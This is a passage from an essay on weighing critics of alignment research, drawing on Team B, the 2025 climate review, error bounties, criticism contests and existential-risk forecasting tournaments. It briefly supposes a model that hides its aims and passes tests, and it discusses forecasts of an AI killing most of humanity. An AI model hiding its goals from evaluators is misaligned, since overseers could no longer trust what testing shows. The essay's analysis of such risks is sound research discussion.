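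Wallop objected that the committee had assessed the procedure without asking which team was right. Moynihan proposed deciding this by how well each line of argument predicted and explained events. He thought the official estimates had failed by that standard and that Team B offered a better chance of success.

### How Team B's claims turned out

Later evidence makes it possible to apply Moynihan's standard. The table follows the comparison by Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, in the CIA's history.

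| Subject | What Team B claimed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 by early 1984 | The Soviet Union had 235, and their range was shorter than Team B thought |
| The newest large missiles | Accurate enough to add to fears for American missiles in their silos | Team B had overestimated their accuracy |
| Mobile missile defences | The Soviet Union would field them | It did not |
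| Mobile long-range missiles | The official estimate was wrong to expect one programme to stay small, and another missile might gain intercontinental range | The Soviet Union deployed none of the first and did not upgrade the second |
| Military spending | Growing, with no restraint from the civilian economy | Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of spending and did not raise it for nine years |

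Garthoff concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate were wrong. His account is from a CIA history, and the agency has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But bomber numbers are hard to dispute, and Mitchell cites the same figures.

Soviet intentions are harder to check. History News Network's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes a 1995 study, based on interviews with former Soviet officials, which found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. During a 1972 exercise, Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their people.

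One of Team B's mistakes was to discount a lack of evidence. American intelligence had found no Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, and Team B suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one in secret. That was possible, but the lack of evidence should have made it seem less likely. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a secret system exists, and a 40% chance that a search would find it if it does. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the system exists falls to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.50), or about 38%.

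Alignment researchers face the same temptation when they test a model for hidden aims and find none. A capable model with hidden aims might also pass, so the result may be only weak evidence. It is still evidence against hidden aims, unless such a model would be more likely than an honest one to pass.

### Pipes's defence and Mitchell's charge

Pipes complained that politicians and journalists asked why his team had reached its conclusions and whom those conclusions would help, but rarely whether they were true. He wrote that no sensible person accuses a doctor who diagnoses a fatal illness of wishing the patient harm. He was right about that, although later evidence has counted against his team's conclusions.

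He makes a better case for studying the old estimates. His team would exist for only a few months, so if it had just offered another estimate, the CIA could have gone back to its usual methods afterwards. He compares such a study to the inquiry into the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which examined NASA's management as well as the part that failed. Critics of alignment research may likewise be more useful if they ask why a laboratory keeps making the same kind of mistake than if they dispute its latest result.

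The size of the exercise's effect is also disputed. Pipes says that Team A's final position agreed with his team's on every essential point. Stoertz replied in a letter to *Commentary* that the agencies had been growing more worried for years, because Soviet weapons programmes kept expanding. He granted that the B teams had made valid points and deserved some credit for later estimates paying more attention to Soviet military doctrine. Garthoff thinks the direct effect was small and that changes on specific weapons came from new evidence. If Pipes is right, he had more influence but also did more harm, because he moved the estimate towards claims that proved false.

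Mitchell, who studies argument and debate, thinks people can take over exercises like this by accepting the rules of fair debate at the start and breaking them when that becomes more useful. In a fair debate, both sides put their case and an outsider decides, but in Mitchell's view, the people who leaked Team B's conclusions made themselves the judges. He also quotes Stansfield Turner, the CIA's next director, who thought the agency's analysts had answered extreme views with extreme views of their own.

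The pattern repeated before the 2003 Iraq war. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, White House officials thought the agencies' assessments of Iraq were too cautious, and a small Pentagon group modelled on Team B re-examined links between terrorists and their supporters. Mitchell argues that such unofficial groups passed misleading claims straight to policy-makers and undercut agencies that disagreed. He doesn't excuse the agencies, whose own data on Iraq were flawed.

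Garthoff adds that the official estimates of the late 1970s and afterwards usually overstated the Soviet threat, so Team B had pushed them further in the wrong direction. He writes that the CIA needed "a more imaginative and far-seeing 'Team C'". Any exercise with a single team of critics can miss objections from the opposite side. If a funder of alignment research asked only for sceptics of extreme risk, it would hear nothing from people who think its grants speed up a dangerous race.

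### The 2025 climate review

An American case from 2025 shows what can happen when a politician chooses the critics. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, picked five authors to review climate science, all of whom question mainstream climate science or policy: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026), he did this shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next national climate assessment.

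The five published a 141-page report on 29 July 2025, after less than five months' work. They argued that warming from carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive attempts to limit it could do more harm than good. That month the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", which holds that greenhouse gases threaten human health. Much of American climate regulation depends on that finding. The agency cited the five authors' work at least 16 times.

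Eight reviewers inside the energy department had seen a draft. As Waldman (2026) reports in *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*, one said it was misleading to describe how carbon dioxide helps plants grow without mentioning the drawbacks. Another said the same of a claim that sea-level rise at American tide gauges was not accelerating. An adviser who helped organise the project told the authors he expected them to reject most of the comments. McKitrick says they went through every comment carefully and revised the draft.

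More than 85 scientists and other experts then published a 459-page reply, over three times the length of the original. They called the report biased, full of errors and unfit to guide policy. A small group of critics can create this much work for a field because a short misleading claim may take several pages to correct.

Two environmental groups sued under a 1972 law on federal advisory committees. S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025) explains that the law requires balanced viewpoints and public meetings. The government eventually stopped contesting the claim. On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the energy department had broken the law, and records showed that the department's advisory group had met in secret at least 18 times. Like the Senate committee in 1978, Young judged the procedure rather than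 the science, and he did not stop the government from using the report.

Two weeks later the Environmental Protection Agency repealed the endangerment finding anyway, on legal grounds. A footnote in the final rule, quoted in Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*, says the agency "is not relying" on the report. Opponents have challenged the repeal in court. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, an August 2026 post on the blog Watts Up With That?, which is hostile to mainstream climate science, complained that the court had still not set a schedule for the main arguments.

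Spencer defends the group's independence. He told Waldman that nobody had restricted what the group covered or pressed its members about their conclusions, and that governments use the reports of the United Nations climate panel in the same way. Government use alone doesn't discredit a report. But hundreds of scientists contribute to the United Nations reports, and Wright's five were all known critics, so officials could predict their conclusions and had no need to press them.

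In an April 2025 email released in the case, Spencer told the group that he hoped to provide enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the endangerment finding into question. The agency then reached the result it wanted without the report, so it is doubtful that any finding by the five would have changed its decision. A government could similarly appoint five sceptics to dismiss the risks of AI, or five alarmed researchers to support a pause.

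### Paying for errors

Paid critics usually work on a smaller scale, looking for mistakes in a single piece of research. In 2020 the psychologist Daniel Lakens and his colleague Leo Tiokhin tried this on a finished study by Nicholas Coles, who had worked with Lakens before. According to Cursor, the magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology, five people from different backgrounds received $200 each. For every error they found, the organisers would give another $100 to a charity of the finder's choice.

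Tiokhin told *Trial and Error* that the critics had raised problems the author hadn't considered. The author decided not to submit the paper and ran more experiments. This is good evidence that paid criticism can change a researcher's mind. But it was one paper, and its author had volunteered. *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) presents the project as a feasibility study, and the project didn't compare the paid critics with unpaid ones.

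A larger scheme called ERROR, which Malte Elson of the University of Bern has presented as a bug bounty for science, pays people to check published papers. The Publication Plan's *Uncovering scientific errors* (2024) gives the rates. Reviewers can earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs, plus up to 2,500 more depending on the scale of the errors. Authors receive 250 francs for taking part and sharing their data, and up to 250 more if the reviewer finds few errors.

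By October 2024, only 17 of the 134 selected papers (about 13%) had their authors' consent. Authors who trust their work are presumably more willing to agree, so the scheme may miss the papers that most need checking. Reviewers with the right skills and no conflict of interest are also hard to find, and alignment research would probably have the same difficulty because the field is so close-knit.

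Software companies have paid for reports of errors for much longer, and their experience suggests that the size of the reward matters. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) found that Google received more high-value bug reports after it raised its payments in July 2024. But somebody has to read every report, and the security company Sophos says in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* that AI has made the flood of invalid ones much worse. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

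Sophos also says that bounties can attract less severe findings than the company would like. A bounty on alignment research could have a similar bias. It might well uncover a coding mistake in an experiment on deceptive models, because a referee can confirm the mistake and pay for it. But a critic who thought the researchers were studying the wrong question altogether would be unable to claim the bounty.

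### Prizes for criticism

Effective altruists have tried paying for these broader objections through essay contests. Their 2022 criticism contest drew 341 entries, and the organisers divided $120,000 among 31 of them. One of the largest prizes went to Jennifer Lin for a review of "biological anchors", a model that Ajeya Cotra had built at the funder Open Philanthropy to forecast when AI would transform the world. So the judges were willing to reward criticism of a forecast that mattered to a major funder.

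In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the contest's rules took the movement's basic framework for granted and so favoured suggestions for doing the same things better. Alexander, in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022), thought people could easily welcome sweeping attacks, because nobody in particular has to change, but found it much harder to hear that a specific project had failed. Both could be right, and a contest that rewards only sweeping criticism or only specific criticism will miss the other kind.

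Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) held its own contest in 2023. It offered $225,000 for essays on how soon AI would match people at most work and how likely people were to lose control of it, with catastrophic results. Several winners disputed views common among its grantees. For example, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that interest rates would be much higher if investors expected such AI soon, whether they thought it would go well or badly, since people who expect to become rich or die soon have less reason to save.

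The announcement of the winners said that the judges did not endorse every argument, and reported no change in the foundation's estimates. There is no clear evidence that either contest changed a funder's view. Judges can admire an essay and award it a prize without changing their minds. The contests may have helped other readers, but nobody seems to have measured that either.

### Guarding against capture

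The choice of critics needs the most care. The Senate committee wanted outside panels to be "broadly representative", but Moynihan reasonably objected that such a panel might lose the sharpness of a rival view. Several teams could together be both representative and sharp if each held a different view and people who shared that view chose its members. A funder of alignment research might ask Kapoor and Narayanan to choose a team that doubts extreme risk, and MIRI to choose one that wants a halt. Both teams would need the same evidence, time and money.

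The sponsor should also agree in writing on the question critics will address before anyone starts. The teams on air defences and missile accuracy had a clear task, while Pipes received vague answers about his and concluded that he could examine whatever he liked. If critics want to examine a field's methods as well as its conclusions, as he did, the sponsor can commission that separately. The people who respond to the critics should be about as senior as the critics themselves.

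Someone outside both teams then has to weigh the arguments. Mitchell draws on an older set of debate rules, under which the contestants agree beforehand to accept an outsider's decision, and nobody decides until both cases have been questioned. Publishing the two reports together on a fixed date would reduce the incentive to leak. Where the evidence must stay secret, the sponsor could at least publish the critics' names and instructions, along with a summary of both cases.

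A sponsor can show good faith by stating beforehand which findings would change its decision and by answering the critics in writing afterwards. If it can't name any, it is probably looking for support rather than criticism.

Finally, each team should make some claims that people can check later. Team B's forecast of 500 bombers by early 1984 was wrong by a factor of two, which is easy to see because it gave a number and a date. The team also wrote that Soviet leaders "may well expect" to achieve military superiority within ten years. That claim was more important, but it was harder to check because it gave no probability and concerned what people in Moscow were thinking.

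## The case for making both sides forecast

Numerical forecasts with dates would also have helped in the quarrel between Pinker and Alexander. Alexander had to search years of Pinker's published doubts for evidence that Pinker had underrated AI's progress. If both men had recorded in 2019 how likely they thought a model was to pass a particular test by 2025, anyone could now compare their estimates without either man having to concede an argument.

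Opponents need to agree on less to make forecasts than to run a joint experiment. They can disagree about theories and each other's motives, as long as they agree on how to tell whether the predicted event has happened. A critic who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still forecast how much money people will lose to AI-assisted fraud. Good talkers also have less of an advantage in forecasting. Pipes's team won its debate with the CIA's junior analysts, but that didn't improve its forecast of Soviet bombers.

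Someone whose forecasts are consistently more accurate than an opponent's probably understands the subject of those forecasts better. It is harder to know whether that understanding extends to the distant events that disputes over AI are mostly about.

### How to score a forecast

Ana and Ben's squared errors were Brier scores. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains that forecasting tournaments use these scores to measure accuracy. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so people expect to do best by stating what they believe. Suppose Ana thinks a model has a 30% chance of passing a test this year and is deciding whether to say so.

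| What Ana says | Score if the model passes | Score if it fails | Score she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last column averages the two scores, weighted by her own belief. For a forecast of 10%, that is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. In general, if she believes *p* and says *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Her forecast doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when she says what she believes.

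Some reasonable-looking rules don't work like this. If the organisers used the plain error instead of its square, Ana's expected error would be 0.42 if she said 30% and 0.30 if she said 0%. She would do best by calling the event impossible, even though she thinks it has a 30% chance of happening.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to use forecasts in the dispute over AI risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute, which includes Philip Tetlock, recruited 169 people. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

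According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the merged teams argued and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the whole process.

The organisers paid for persuasion as well as accuracy. They gave prizes for written explanations that improved other people's forecasts, so a persuasive but misleading case was not supposed to win. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they wrote of changing people's views "in the right direction".

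Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring instead. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others' answers best scored highest. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that high scorers in both groups tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk.

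The superforecasters' higher scores would favour the sceptics if people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting the distant future, but nobody has established that. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters scored higher because they were good at predicting one another's opinions. They are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

The two sides were furthest apart on AI. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. For extinction, which included any fall in the population below 5,000, the figures were 0.38% and 3%.

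That last disagreement would barely affect the Brier score. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% scores about 0.00001, although the first probability is about eight times the second.

The disagreement was not mainly about when very capable AI will arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or had transformed the world to a similar degree. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before.

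The teams' recorded arguments suggest why. Sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Others answered that an AI system would have many possible methods and might need to succeed only once.

The two groups disagreed less about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various dangers. Researchers who want to make better decisions might learn more from asking that question than from arguing again about extinction.

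### Why so few people changed their minds

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome soon. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

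Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalls that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback often took more than a week. By then, this participant had forgotten the details and had to rely on their own notes. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. Both explanations could be right, and the tournament had no comparison group to distinguish between them.

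The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Bender and her colleagues could reasonably say that a tournament like this compares people sympathetic to the field with professional forecasters and leaves out the field's critics.

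### Which forecasts came true

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI developments that later occurred.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
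| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. But over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the AI results alone don't show that people who worry about AI are better forecasters overall. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

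The climate questions help explain this. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts' errors were larger. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million, and the experts' 0.60 million. The experts may have expected all technology to move faster, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

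AI experts also did poorly in an earlier forecasting contest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked professional forecasters in 2021 to predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They guessed too low, and again in a follow-up contest for 2023, but AI experts guessed even lower. Alexander Wei, one of Steinhardt's students, predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. That month, Wei announced that an OpenAI model he had helped build had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

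The 2025 study also compared people with two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the simple methods do well on those. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat extending the trend.

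For disputes about extinction, the most important finding is that participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relationship with their estimates of long-term risk. So neither side can use the results to dismiss the other as bad forecasters. But 38 questions are not many for ranking individuals, and luck could easily hide a modest relationship.

More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

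### Following the same people over time

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, the institute's ongoing three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The survey can show whether their views change as AI changes.

In summer 2025, LEAP asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 is comparable to agriculture. The panel answered again the following spring. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap fell by about half in nine months. Because LEAP is a survey rather than a persuasion contest, news about AI probably changed the forecasts more than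 argument did.

The two groups may still be making the same mistake. In the survey, they forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. For the forecasts to be right, progress would have had to almost stop for the rest of the year.

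LEAP also asks people to forecast under different assumptions, which can show what a disagreement is about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose two people accept both figures and consider only these two scenarios. If one thinks rapid progress is 80% likely and the other thinks it is 10% likely, their overall estimates are 8.4% and 2.8%. They disagree only about the speed of progress, which will be known by 2030.

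The same survey also covered nearer and smaller dangers. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and experts 62%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Reported American losses from cybercrime were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Critics who care most about present harms could make forecasts on questions like these without accepting anything about superintelligence.

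Even specialists have trouble with the wording of forecasting questions. Panellists gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Opponents who had staked their reputations on the question could have argued for weeks about whether it should count.

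### Bets between opponents

Two people can compare forecasts without a tournament. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, were arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden leaps. They looked for an event they disagreed about and settled on whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post from February 2022, Christiano put the chance at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's as at least 16%.

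Yudkowsky and Christiano were betting credibility rather than money. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so if it happened, an onlooker who had trusted them equally would have reason to trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If it didn't happen, Christiano would gain by a factor of only 1.1, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano thought it would also be reasonable to update less than this, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

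Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO in July 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold. According to a comment under the original post, Christiano confirmed that the event had happened.

Christiano had written down in advance how a gold medal would change his views. It might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. This habit is useful because it stops the loser from deciding afterwards that the result was unimportant.

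He also wrote that a gold medal would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many companies compete, because he had never worked on automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he added that his first estimate had been much lower. He had raised it within a week after looking at old Olympiad problems, without any news about AI, so the bet partly measured how well he remembered the Olympiad.

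The choice of problems mattered too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were unusually easy for the competition and no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was harder than any AI had solved. Christiano had put the chance of an AI system solving the hardest problem at 4%, and neither company's system solved it. Yudkowsky had not given a probability for that.

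They had tried to find a better bet. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view made it more likely that the world economy would double within four years at some point before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. In that case, Yudkowsky would collect his winnings just before the end. People who disagree about catastrophe can bet on earlier events, but they may expect much the same things until the catastrophe itself.

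### Evidence behind the number

Pinker's gibe about "moods with decimal points" is a serious objection to this approach. A probability of 5% may come from thousands of similar cases or from a guess, and it looks the same either way. The tournament's organisers found an example when they surveyed the public. A commenter on their announcement points out that people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, but the tournament hadn't tested how much less.

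In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn treats whatever remains as ignorance.

Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The evidence against is 2/6, so the Plausibility of a star, meaning whatever the evidence doesn't rule out, is 4/6. If you had to give one probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars, but that number doesn't show that there are three sides you haven't seen.

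Two forecasters can give the same probability and mean different things by it. Lohn calculates the probability of an event by dividing the evidence for it by all the evidence for and against. Someone who assigns 0.25 to the evidence for catastrophe and 0.75 to the evidence against gets 25%, but so does someone who assigns 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 to the unknown. The first person thinks they understand the danger fairly well, while the second admits knowing almost nothing.

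The difference also affects how people combine opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, because each has some evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against. If the remainders are evidence against, their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on how the analyst handles the conflict between them. The analyst therefore has to ask the experts which they meant before combining their numbers.

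Lohn concedes that this method's rules for combining evidence can produce strange results, that its figures are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that they may prove less accurate than ordinary probabilities. A person who assigns nearly everything to ignorance is also very hard to prove wrong. And opponents who disagree about what should count as evidence for policy may answer the extra questions differently for that reason alone. So the extra questions can't replace scored forecasts.

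Forecasts could still help opponents find the source of their disagreement. In a later collaboration of 22 people, the sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and the worried group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same amount of evidence for catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics would then have 0.4995 of evidence against it, and the worried group only 0.0015. In that case, the worried group could stop repeating why AI might be dangerous and ask the sceptics what makes them so confident that it isn't.

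## The case for limiting engagement with hostile critics

Scored forecasts only work with critics who will write down a probability and wait for the outcome. Many hostile critics won't, so researchers still have to decide how much time to spend on them. Under limited engagement, researchers answer good objections no matter who raises them, but turn down most debates, social media quarrels and demands for further replies.

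Researchers have limited time, and critics can use it up with little effort, as the long reply to the 2025 climate report showed. Answering critics one day a week takes a fifth of an alignment researcher's working time, and the critics who write most often don't necessarily have the best objections. Some may not want an answer at all. If a company pays someone to delay regulation, for example, that person succeeds for as long as the argument continues.

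### What hostile criticism can cost

*Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) argues that some dissent slows science down, although philosophers have usually treated dissent as good for science. Scientists have to keep answering objections they have already answered, and they become afraid to study certain subjects or to state their conclusions as firmly as the evidence allows.

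Their main example is a graph of northern hemisphere temperatures since 1400 that Michael Mann and two colleagues published in 1998. The sharp rise at the end earned it the nickname "hockey stick". Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither a climate scientist, published critiques in 2003 and 2005. (McKitrick later helped write the 2025 report.) According to Biddle and Leuschner, the first critique used an incorrect version of the data and the second discarded a real pattern as noise.

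Climate scientists soon rejected both critiques, but The Wall Street Journal portrayed McIntyre as a brave outsider. Congressman Joe Barton cited the newspaper's article in a letter to Mann demanding his funding sources, his computer code and an account of his work for the United Nations climate panel. Barton wrongly implied that he could compel an answer, and Mann had to find lawyers and spend a lot of time replying. A National Academy of Sciences report later supported the research, with high confidence about the past 400 years and less about earlier centuries, but Barton still held hearings on the graph.

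It is harder to show that attacks like these make other scientists timid. Two climate scientists told the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway that they or their colleagues had softened their claims for fear of attack. Several studies have found that the United Nations panel's reports underestimated emissions and sea-level rise. But scientists generally try harder to avoid false alarms than to avoid missing a danger, which could explain the underestimates even if nobody was afraid. Some climate scientists have received death threats, which probably drove some of them out of the field, but Biddle and Leuschner's evidence is only about caution. They stress that they know of no evidence that the dissenting scientists made the threats.

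Constant attack may damage people's thinking too. *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt* argues that such criticism creates conditions in which intellectual vices develop. For instance, a researcher who has spent years fending off bad objections may stop listening to good ones.

A reply can also make a weak objection look important, because onlookers may assume that experts only argue with serious critics. But silence doesn't always keep a critic obscure. In 2023 one effective altruist complained that the movement had ignored Émile Torres, a former member who had become one of its fiercest critics, and that Torres's ideas had spread among academics anyway. Biddle and Leuschner themselves think that climate scientists should answer even baseless objections once newspapers and politicians have taken them up. By then the objection already looks important, so a reply does little to raise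 its standing.

### A test for harmful dissent

A critic's motive may not be the best guide to whether researchers should engage. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, once offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the United Nations climate panel. Biddle and Leuschner think the offer was harmful, but not simply because it had a political purpose. Scientists often hope for a particular result, and the desire for money or fame can encourage them to try approaches that others neglect. It is also very hard to prove that somebody cares only about money, and some climate sceptics sincerely believe what they say.

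Biddle and Leuschner look at which mistakes a piece of research risks making and who those mistakes would harm. One example is research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles human oestrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies linked low doses to harm, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies had used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. That choice made a false alarm less likely, which suited the manufacturers, but it made the studies more likely to miss a real danger to the public. It also broke an explicit rule in toxicology that researchers should choose animals that respond to the kind of chemical they are testing.

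Miller argues in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* that dissent from a hypothesis harms inquiry if it meets four conditions at once. Miller's model case is the long denial that smoking causes cancer. The last column of the table applies the same conditions to AI.

| Condition | Denying that smoking causes cancer | Denying that AI could cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would do severe harm | Smokers and people near them fell ill and died | People would be unprepared for a catastrophe |
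| The dissenting research breaks established standards | It relied on dubious standards | Hard to judge, because there are few established standards for studying such a risk |
| It avoids mistakes that would hurt producers and tolerates mistakes that would hurt the public | It protected tobacco profits at the expense of health | True of some arguments against regulation, but not of Gebru's, since she wants companies to face more oversight |
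| Different people would pay for the two kinds of mistake | The public bore most of the harm | Only partly, because a catastrophe would also kill executives, and needless delay could cost patients a cure |

The test applies well to tobacco but not to AI. Bostrom's argument for speed is an especially difficult case, because he thinks excessive caution would harm the public by leaving people to die of old age.

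*On epistemically detrimental dissent* proposes a simpler account, in which the harm comes from skewed research that reaches a wide public. It argues that severe consequences and outside agendas are neither necessary nor sufficient for that harm. This account is easier to apply to AI because an outsider can examine a study and trace its publicity without first deciding whose interests count as the public's.

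### Why bad dissent is hard to pick out

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that any such test will work. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, they argue that treating dissent as an obstacle to public policy is "both misguided and dangerous". In *The Fight against Doubt*, a review of their 2018 book of the same name, Furman explains that every rule they examined would exclude some useful disagreement along with the bad. A ban on critics with a financial stake, for example, would exclude Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the United Nations climate panel who invested in alternative energy.

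Miller sets out more specific objections to Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS do great harm, but the condition about producers does not cover them because their claims go against the interests of drug companies. The condition about standards is weak because the two sides often accept the same rule but disagree about whether somebody broke it, for instance when one group sees a signal in the data and the other sees noise.

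Even a fairly good test for bad faith would exclude many honest critics. Suppose that 100 people criticise a laboratory and 20 of them are acting in bad faith. A test that catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag 18 critics acting in bad faith and 8 honest ones, so almost a third of the people it excludes will be honest. No such test exists for critics of AI research, and people's judgments about motives are probably much less reliable.

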